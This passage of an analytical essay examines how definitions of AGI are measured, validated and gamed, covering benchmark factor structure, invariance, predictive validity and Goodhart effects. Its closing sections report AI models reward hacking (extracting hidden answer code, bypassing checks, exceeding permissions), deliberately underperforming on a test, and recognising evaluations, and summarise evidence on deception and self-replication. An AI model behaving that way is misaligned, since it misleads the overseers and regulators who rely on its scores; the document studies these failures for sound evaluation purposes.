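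Researchers can adjust for this by asking whether a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date is also unusually good at other things. In Krakauer's set of 19 models, the adjustment reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. In Zhu's data, it reduced the first of three factors from 75% to 60% of the variance the benchmarks share. The sample was too small to estimate this change precisely, and the uncertainty interval ran from a rise of 5 percentage points to a drop of 33.

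Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. By Zhu's account, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for size, which is about the same as the figure for humans.

The raw figures probably overstate the general factor, and the adjusted ones may understate it. Newer models are better partly because companies have learned to build more capable systems, so if general capability exists and has improved over time, adjusting for date removes much of what the researcher is trying to measure.

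Models are also related to one another in ways that people in a psychologist's sample are not. Many small models are retrained versions of a few large ones, which is why Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their original sample. In Zhu's data, one model can appear several times with different amounts of reasoning. Counting each model only once left 89 models and raised the first factor's share from 75% to 90%. Companies train on much the same internet text, so a gap in that text would be a weakness shared by all their models. They also use benchmark results to decide what to improve, whereas people are not designed to do well on intelligence tests such as Raven's matrices.

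Model size and training data are shared causes of high scores on different tests. This gives Agüera y Arcas some support, since a model that gets better at predicting text does seem to get better at many things at once. A cause can still affect many abilities without acting through one general ability. Better nutrition, for example, makes children both taller and healthier, but it doesn't follow that height and health are one attribute.

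Experiments could show better than another factor analysis whether models' scores on different tests correlate because of a shared capacity or because companies train each model on many skills at once. A laboratory could give several copies of the same model extra training, each in a different skill, and then test every copy on all the skills. If training in programming also improved legal reasoning and planning, that would suggest a shared capacity. If each copy improved only at the skill it was trained in, the companies' broad training would seem the more likely explanation.

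### Whether a score means the same for people and models

Most definitions of AGI compare AI with people, so they need measurement invariance as well as a pattern of correlations among models. Measurement invariance means that a person and a model with the same ability have the same expected score. Suppose English and Japanese pupils take a mathematics test written in English. The test might rank the pupils correctly within each country and still make the Japanese pupils seem worse at mathematics than they are, because some of them struggle with the language.

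Psychologists distinguish several degrees of invariance. The weakest requires that the same questions group together in both populations. A stronger degree requires that a given rise in ability raise the score on each question by the same amount in both populations. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which means that members of either population with equal ability must also get equal scores on each question. A claim that a model has reached the level of "a well-educated adult" depends on scalar invariance.

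There is good reason to doubt that a test score means the same thing for an AI model as for a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the capabilities of current systems as "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Suppose a person and a model both score 70 out of 100. The person has probably missed the 30 hardest questions. If the model missed 30 questions scattered through the test, including some of the easiest, we can't expect it to answer a new easy question as reliably as the person would.

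Questionnaires are one example of a human test that can work badly on language models. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values. For 16 of the models, they compared the answers with the model's behaviour in ordinary tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women to test for sexism, recommended neighbourhoods in American cities to white and Black users to test for racism, and gave advice on dilemmas to test moral values.

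Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. On its own, this would be convergent evidence that the questionnaires worked. But both sexism and racism scores correlated negatively with behaviour, so models with lower scores tended to behave in more prejudiced ways. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with praise for their warmth. For moral values, the correlations with behaviour were weak or negative.

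Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers models' safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Many models' answers also depended heavily on how the questions were laid out. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

*GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, reports an even simpler failure. Many questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", to catch people who agree with everything. Scores on the two kinds of statement were negatively correlated in people, as they should be (−0.69 to −0.82), but positively correlated in language models (+0.61 to +0.81). The models tended to agree or disagree regardless of content, and this kind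 of bias accounted for more than 80% of the variance in their answers.

These results concern attitudes. Ability tests are harder to distort in this way, because a model can't solve a puzzle by giving the socially acceptable answer, but they can fail in other ways. A model may remember a published question, or misread the picture in a puzzle it could otherwise solve. Jung and colleagues used only one task for each type of behaviour and did not formally test for invariance. They think nobody yet knows how to sample models properly for such a test, or even whether a model that can adopt a thousand personas should count as one individual or as a population.

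Strict invariance may be too demanding a requirement. *GYROval* notes that researchers dispute whether comparisons need it, and that a well-known survey index of human values lacks it even between countries. A tester could apply a weaker standard and check whether people and models with equal scores also do equally well at some later task. Jung and colleagues' questionnaires would fail this check, since the scores did not predict behaviour even among the models.

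### Four verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

If the four kinds of definition measure a single attribute, they should mostly give the same result for a given model. GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because OpenAI's president announced the AGI era at its launch.

| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Economic work | Passed 59.3% of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% of AutomationBench; no GDPval score at launch | Undecided |
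| Human cognitive abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in all ten domains | Impossible to give without the ten scores |
| Efficient learning | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Passed the test with the better harness, but the definition covers many more skills |
| Autonomous work | Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back its work on every staff task | Not met on these tasks |

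No row contains a clear yes. Even a high GDPval score would not settle the first verdict, because that benchmark leaves out physical work. A METR time horizon would not settle the fourth verdict, because METR does not say how many hours the horizon must reach for a system to count as AGI.

Even under the third verdict, the most favourable, success does not establish AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended work. Epoch AI's tests later confirmed that expectation.

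Some people would judge whether Astra is AGI without any of these tests. Agüera y Arcas would presumably say it is, since he counts much weaker models as AGI. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

Definitions that measure the same construct can still give different verdicts if their pass marks differ. A child who is 130 cm tall can go on a fairground ride that admits people over 120 cm but not on one that admits people over 140 cm, although both rules measure height. The definitions of AGI have very different pass marks, from half of all work to full marks in ten domains, so they could give different verdicts on Astra even if they all measured the same thing. Comparing how the definitions rank models is more informative, because a ranking doesn't depend on the pass mark.

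Comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a small step in that direction. The first two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the third from OpenAI and the fourth from ARC Prize.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 |
| Coding Agent Index | 65 | 67 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |

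Astra and Sol are level on an index that combines many benchmarks, but Astra scores eight times as much as Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains part of this gap, since Sol did much better once OpenAI changed it. Someone who believed in a single general capability could therefore blame that part of the disagreement on a bad measure. But Astra far outscored Sol even when both used the same harness, so the harness does not explain the whole difference. Astra may have been better at working out unfamiliar rules, or at writing useful notes to itself, without knowing more or reasoning better about the questions in the index.

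One pair of models is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations. Even benchmarks that correlate at 0.79 share only about 62% of their variance (0.79 squared), so a model can still excel on one and not on another.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether psychological tests measure separate attributes. The tester measures each attribute with at least two tests in different formats. For AGI, a tester might measure efficient learning with games and with an invented language, and paid work with written reports and with long computer tasks. The tester would run all four tests on dozens of models released at about the same time. If scores on the two learning tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the work tests, learning is a separate construct. If all four sets of scores correlate equally strongly, a single construct is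 the simpler explanation. If the two learning tests don't correlate even with each other, at least one of them is a bad measure of learning.

Zhu's study comes close to this for paid work, and found no separate construct. Its 12 benchmarks mainly covered knowledge, coding, following instructions and office tasks, so it doesn't show whether learning in unfamiliar settings or lasting memory would be separate constructs. If they were, Astra's near-perfect score on the games and its rejected work at Epoch AI could both be accurate measurements of different abilities, and averaging them would hide the difference.

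## Whether test scores predict performance outside the test

If a company wants GPT-6 Astra to prepare its accounts, it wants to know how good the accounts will be, and it may not care how many separate abilities the model has. On a pragmatic view of testing, a score is good enough if it predicts such results, whatever it measures. This view avoids the dispute about whether general intelligence exists, and anyone can check the predictions against what happens.

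A prediction can fail without warning if nobody knows why it worked. Suppose the largest models do best both on a vocabulary test and at bookkeeping. A firm could then use vocabulary scores to choose a model for bookkeeping. But if a developer trains a small model on rare words alone, its vocabulary score will rise and its bookkeeping will stay the same. A firm that knew the correlation came from model size would not trust the small model's score. Pragmatists can reply that the firm should keep checking its predictions, but that requires steady evidence of how models with different scores perform at work.

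### What benchmark designers offer as evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined the evidence behind 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them with a keyword search, a language model and finally a review by 29 experts. The experts recorded what each benchmark's designers wanted to measure, how they chose and scored the tasks, and how they justified their conclusions.

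Of the papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity. 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest had little basis for judging whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

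These percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review stops at 2024, so it does not cover GDPval or ARC-AGI-3.

Designers can compare a new benchmark with an older one, as 35% of the papers did. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks, warns that researchers have established the construct validity of few, if any, existing benchmarks. If the older benchmark is invalid, agreement with it is no evidence that the new one is valid.

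### Predicting other tests and predicting work

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) applies a stricter test to benchmarks of common sense. Since better models tend to do better at everything, the researchers asked whether commonsense scores improved predictions that already accounted for a model's size and its results on other benchmarks. They also checked the predictions on model families left out of the analysis. Commonsense scores were an uneven predictor of how well models handled tasks involving implied meaning, and reworked versions of the benchmarks predicted little better than the originals. The design is good, but the outcomes being predicted were also test scores.

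*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to paid work. The researchers generated a benchmark for each occupation and compared the scores with GDPval scores for the same occupations. The rank correlation averaged 0.67. This is useful convergent evidence, but because GDPval is also a test, it doesn't show that the scores predict performance outside tests.

The researchers also compared predictions with actual use. For each group of occupations, they estimated the share of tasks on which AI could save time and the share for which people already used Anthropic's Claude to a significant extent. The predicted share was higher in every group, from which they infer that AI could help with far more tasks than people use it for. But the same gap would appear if people had tried AI on those tasks and found that it didn't help. Use also depends on prices, habits and company rules,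 so it is a poor standard for judging predictions about capability.

Naam's comparison of METR-style time horizons with work inside OpenAI and Google uses better outcomes, because it covers tasks employees wanted done. It suggests that models can complete much longer tasks on the test than at work. This is evidence about the models' level of performance, but it doesn't show whether the models that lead on the test also lead at work.

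### Predicting loss of control

Some of the most important predictions are about events that nobody wants to observe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. It gives 25 grades because some studies cover more than one property.

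Three raters judged each combination on construct validity, content validity (whether the test covers the whole property) and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment). The table counts their final grades.

| | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity | 0 | 24 | 1 |

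Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". The label describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They gave the same label to six of the eight properties. They called situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) "weakly implausible", and autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies of it disagreed.

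The sample included two of METR's time-horizon studies as evidence of agency, so the raters judged how well a time horizon shows that a system can act independently and pursue goals. They graded the original study "proceed with caution" on all three counts, and they graded the construct validity of the study of other kinds of work "insufficient".

The grades are rough. All three raters agreed on only 60% of the scores, and they chose "proceed with caution" so often that the scale hardly separates the studies. When Uuk and colleagues considered stricter and more generous scoring, the verdict on situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". The models in the studies also date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues stress that weak evidence of a danger does not mean the danger is small.

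They also think strong external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties. Researchers can't responsibly release a model to find out whether it will spread across the internet as a laboratory test predicted. The pragmatic view offers little help because nobody can collect the outcomes. A regulator has to rely on an explanation of why the test should predict the danger, which means asking what the test measures.

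### Why sound findings may not add up

Kane described the route from a score to a decision as a chain of inferences, each needing its own evidence. In *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, Brett Reynolds adds that the inferences must also connect to one another, even when there is good evidence for each.

For example, suppose one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. A second finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by an application that searches for cases itself. Both findings could be correct even if a fifth of the checked memos were defective. This would happen if the application's search missed a controlling case, one the court would have to follow, in 20% of requests and the lawyers did not notice. The first study did not test searching, and the second counted only invented citations.

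Similarly, Reynolds describes how vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools searched trusted databases. The vendors were inferring the quality of the answers from the quality of the database. When Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested the tools in a preregistered study, those from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. A model's benchmark scores through an API may not carry over even to a plain chatbot, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026).

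Findings can also fail to combine when the studies do match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the quality of its draft and Z the quality of the memo after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over the possible draft outcomes d

The first term on the right is how well review works on drafts from systems *with that benchmark score*. A study of reviewers usually gives only P(Z | D), the average over all systems. The average is a safe substitute if review works equally well on every system's drafts, but review may work better on some systems' drafts than on others. Suppose reviewers catch every invented citation but never notice a missing case, and two systems each write 100 memos.

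| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a missing case | 8 | 0 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 2 | 70 |
| Defective memos after review, predicted from the average | 1 | 7 |
| Defective memos after review, actual | 8 | 0 |

The system with the better benchmark score produces the worse final memos. Reviewers catch 72 of the 80 defects overall, or 90%, but applying that average to each system would wrongly suggest that a tenth of its defects remain.

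Reynolds uses a made-up case about an Ontario employment-law practice to follow the whole chain from benchmark score to draft, reviewed memo and permission for use. The practice tests a drafting tool on 200 past requests about termination clauses and 200 about how much notice an employer must give. It will accept a defect rate of at most 3% after review, and no citations to sources that can't be found. For termination clauses, 38 drafts are defective but only one remains so after review. The practice can be 95% confident that the true rate after review is below 2.4%, which supports this use. For notice, 52 drafts are defective and 18 remain so after review, which rules out that use. The practice would have been wrong to conclude that the tool was simply "good at employment law". Even for termination clauses, permission also depends on costs, professional duties and the alternatives.

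These verdicts don't depend on the benchmark. The practice tested one tool built on one model, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests, and the study can't show whether higher scores go with fewer defects. For a single employer, a local test like this is usually a better guide than a general score. A regulator who has to decide before a model reaches thousands of workplaces needs a general measure more, because they can't test the model in all of them.

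### Goodman's riddle and general capability

Reynolds draws on a puzzle about induction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If every emerald examined so far has been green, this supports the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. But it fits equally well with the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue if first examined later. As long as that date is in the future, the two hypotheses predict the same color for every emerald examined so far, but different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

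A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning may be generally capable, or it may be capable only when tasks are short, the instructions are complete and the format is familiar. Adding chemistry and history tests in the same format won't show which is true, because both hypotheses predict that the model will pass. A month-long project, or one in which the client changes the requirements halfway through, could distinguish the two hypotheses. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains and GDPval's 44 occupations cover many subjects, but most of their tasks are self-contained.

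A defender of general capability could reply that doubts about AI may be as contrived as "grue", which nobody takes seriously. Goodman preferred "green" because it had a long record of successful predictions. "Intelligent" has a good record with people, since someone who does well in four school subjects can usually learn a fifth, but its record with AI models is short and mixed. The narrower hypothesis also has some support from METR's messier tasks and Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work.

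### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If a score records only whether a model *can* succeed, it can mislead people about how the model will perform in use, even on the tasks the test covers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those without steam.

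The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate how often a model that tried each question in a group four times would get all 16 answers right, and how often it would get at least one right.

| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
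| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers to the same question had to be right. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 61% of the time if its errors were independent. The leading models did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

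Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models fail at everyday questions. The figures also don't show that models are less reliable than people. People working without tools answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time, but nobody tested them repeatedly. If their errors were independent, they would get four such questions in a row right about 68% of the time.

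Different types of question are hard for people and for models. Across 19 types, their accuracy correlated at −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy.

A definition that records only the best performance would miss differences in how consistently models answer correctly. Gignac and Szodorai, for example, define intelligence by a *maximal* capacity. The closest measure to that is whether a model gets at least one of 16 answers right, and on it Claude Opus 5.5 scores within one percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra. When all 16 answers must be right, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 29 points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra.

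As with time horizons, the right standard depends on the use. A mathematician with proof-checking software can run a model a hundred times and keep the one proof that works, but a nurse who uses a model to read doses from photographed labels can't discard the wrong answers without reading every label herself. A definition of AGI should therefore specify how many attempts a system gets and whether one success is enough.

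### How to test a definition's predictions

To test a definition of AGI, researchers could first write down a prediction, for example that models with higher scores will produce more work that clients accept without corrections. They would then score about 30 models and give them all the same sample of real projects from many employers. Clients would judge the work without knowing which model produced it. Over several months, the researchers would record how much work the clients accepted, how long corrections took and how many serious errors were found later.

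The sample size in such a study is the number of models. If researchers tested ten models and found a correlation of 0.67 between score and results, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.91. With 30 models, it would run from about 0.41 to 0.83. Adding projects would make the estimate of each model's performance more precise but would not increase the sample size. Several versions of one model would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. METR's experiment on speeding up AI training measured results carefully, but it compared only two models.

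Scores based on the definition would also have to predict performance outside the test better than simpler predictors do, such as a model's release date or its average score on existing benchmarks. Researchers could check this on families of models they had left out of the analysis, as in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. This standard would be hard to meet, since a plain average of other benchmarks already predicted economic scores well in Zhu's data.

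If employees worked with the models, the study would also need the safeguards of a randomised trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed, watching for people in the control group who use AI without permission, and stating which workers, tasks and systems the findings cover.

Testing the pass mark is harder. A correlation can show that higher scores go with better work, but not that anything important changes at the score that counts as AGI. To test that, researchers have to compare systems above and below the pass mark, and at first there may be none above it. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100 points, and GPT-5 scored 57, so any forecast of how a system with 100 points would perform at work has to extrapolate well beyond the systems it is based on. The researchers would need to repeat the study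 as models reached the pass mark, and to say beforehand what results would count against the definition. If models that passed did no better on the projects than models that had just missed, the pass mark would be arbitrary as a guide to that kind of work.

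## How each definition can be gamed

Gaming a definition means changing a score, or the conclusion people draw from it, without a matching change in capability. A pass mark gives people a reason to do this. If a company gains a contractual right when its model scores 80 points, and the model scores 78, the easiest way to gain two more points may be to run the test again.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens, three of which matter most for AGI tests.

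One way to game a definition is to select on noise. Every score depends on luck as well as capability, so a company that publishes its highest-scoring model has selected partly for luck, and the score will usually overstate what the model can do. Manheim and Garrabrant think any imperfect measure has this problem.

Another way to game a definition is to push its measure beyond the range where it tracked the capability. Their example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Similarly, a higher score on a programming benchmark may correlate with better code among models that pass half the tests, but once models pass nearly all of them, developers may be able to gain the last few points only by fitting the quirks of the scorer.

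People can also raise a score directly, without improving the ability it is meant to measure, as when a teacher alters pupils' grades. The AI equivalents are giving a model the test answers and letting it tamper with the scorer.

The damage from gaming depends on the size of the errors it introduces. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the system with the highest score still tends to be good, though not as good as its score suggests. If very large errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scores can go with a worse system. Cheating plausibly produces errors of this kind. It usually adds nothing to a score, but an agent that finds the answer file can go from 20% to 100%, so the highest scores need the most checking.

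### Gaming the score and gaming the definition

Leaked answers and repeated attempts can raise the score on a fixed test. A developer can also alter the definition by changing the tasks, the people the model is compared with, or the judge. Suppose AGI is defined as doing a list of jobs better than people do. A company could drop roofing from the list, compare its model with random adults instead of professionals, or replace paying clients with a lenient AI judge. Any of these changes might turn a fail into a pass, even though the model is the same.

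Scores can depend heavily on the choice of judge. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human evaluators did. Some agent tests also use a language model to play the customer, and Caban cites a study in which changing the simulated customer moved agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing agents, and 26 of them gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders, so their readers can't tell how much the results depended on the grader.

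It also matters who controls the tasks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, kept the funding secret until o3 came out, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI may well have kept its word, but outsiders had no way to check.

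Statistics offer little protection against a changed definition, because every number in the report may be correct. The best protection is to publish the comparison group and the rules for selecting and grading tasks before anyone tests a model.

### High scores and low scores

A developer wants a high score when the AGI label brings prestige or a contractual right, and a low one when it brings duties, such as extra safety testing. The other party to the contract may want the opposite. A company may also want both results for the same model, a high score for customers and a low one for the regulator. With Astra, OpenAI could have gotten either result by choosing the harness. Requiring companies to give regulators every score they use in advertising would make it harder to show the two audiences different results.

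Developers can exploit random error in either direction. Suppose the threshold is 80 and the test has a standard error of 3 points. A model with a true score of 78, meaning its average over endless repetitions, needs at least 2 points of luck to pass, or two thirds of a standard error. If errors are normally distributed, it passes 25% of the time. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports the best, the chance that all five fall short is 0.7475⁵, or about 23%, so the model has a 77% chance of passing.

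Taking the lowest of several scores can likewise keep a model with a true score of 82 below the line of 80. The chance of scoring under 80 is 25% on one test and 77% for the lowest of five.

| Reported score | Chance that a model at 78 passes | Chance that a model at 82 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 25% | 75% |
| Best of five | 77% | 99.9% |
| Lowest of five | 0.1% | 23% |
| Average of all five | 7% | 93% |

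If developers must report every run and are judged on the average, extra tests make a wrong verdict less likely rather than more likely. But averaging removes only random error, so it can't correct for leaked answers, which would make all five scores too high.

The five tests must also be independent. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so picking the best of many versions benefits less from luck than picking the best of as many independent models. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that picking the best of 27 related versions requires the same correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions are.

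### Training on test material

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchmaxxing", in which a developer trains a model on material similar to a benchmark, from "benchleaking", in which the benchmark's own questions enter the training data. To detect leaks, the researchers gave four base models (models trained only to continue text) some solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they answered it. Some models wrote the test's next questions, in order and with the answers.

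Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including the misspelling "examble". The researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted figures are probably too low, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them.

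Finished models also show signs of leaks. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. The instructions don't mention these ranges, but when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. An automatic judge found possible hidden rules in this model's reasoning on 14% of tasks, compared with 2% for its predecessor.

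The researchers also compared scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on slightly modified versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of the drop may be because the modified tasks are harder. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) found that rewording one benchmark lowered scores by about 21 points even for models with no known contamination.

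Xiao and Cheng corrected for this and found that 47 public models ranked almost identically on original and reworded questions, with a correlation of 0.997. They conclude that contamination mostly raises all the models' scores together, which does little harm to someone choosing between two models. It matters much more for a fixed threshold. If leaks add five points to every score, the ranking stays the same, but models with true scores between 75 and 80 now pass a threshold of 80. The 47 models are also fairly old, from around the time of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. ERNIE's fall from first to last shows that leaks can change a ranking when one model's training data contains far more of the test than its rivals' data does.

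### Selective reporting

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. This difference is well within the margin of error, so a company that kept the higher score would have gained several places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their judgement.

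Small leads on a leaderboard often mean little, even without hidden selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of the pairs, the evidence was too weak to show that the higher-ranked model was better.

A company can also select a different model for each test. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" in this way. This would be a serious problem for a definition that combines ten domains, such as Hendrycks and colleagues', because ten specialised models could together score 100 points even if no single model came close.

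### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the model itself games the test, and its developer may not want it to. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded deliberate manipulation from its analysis because its models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies".

When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

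| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the lowest figure may understate its capability. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. If a contract had set its threshold at a horizon of 50 hours without specifying how to treat cheating, both sides could have claimed to be right about whether Sol met it.

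*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found simple exploits that worked on almost every task in nine of them. The audit doesn't show how often models use such exploits, and the rates vary widely. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rates can also change quickly between generations. OpenAI reports that, on difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test itself, and it measured only whether models exceed their permissions, which is one part of reward hacking.

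Good design can stop cheating from raising scores. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long programming tasks, agents submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks in 10.2% of 1,300 runs. The defences caught all 132 attempts, and none earned credit. But the audit could find only exploits that left traces, so there may have been others.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can make a score too high or too low. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 deliberately failed a chemistry test when it had reason to think a high score would count against it.

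Deliberate underperformance is most worrying when a high score brings restrictions, because a regulator, and possibly the developer, could mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one. One example doesn't show how common the behaviour is, and most evidence on test recognition concerns how models behave, not how capable they are. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising tests much more often in traditional evaluations than in realistic simulations of ordinary use, so more realistic tests should help. Regulators can also compare a suspiciously low score with what the model does for its users, since a model that fails a chemistry test but helps chemists every day is probably more capable than its score suggests.

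### How the four definitions compare

The four kinds of definition have different weak points, and the weak point depends on which result somebody wants.

| Definition | Cheapest way to a high result | Cheapest way to a low result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic work | Choose favourable tasks and lenient judges | Include work the model can't attempt |
| Human cognitive abilities | Train on familiar types of test question | Lose points in a single domain |
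| Efficient learning | Practise on similar puzzles beforehand | Use a harness that limits memory |
| Autonomous work | Exploit the automatic scorer | Cut the time or the number of attempts |

Economic definitions are easiest to game through the choice of tasks, since almost any model looks good on some part of the economy and bad on another. The profit measure is even easier to game, because a company can change its profits by changing its prices. The best safeguard is an independent body that fixes the mix of work in advance, collects new projects and has professionals grade them blind, with enough time to open every file.

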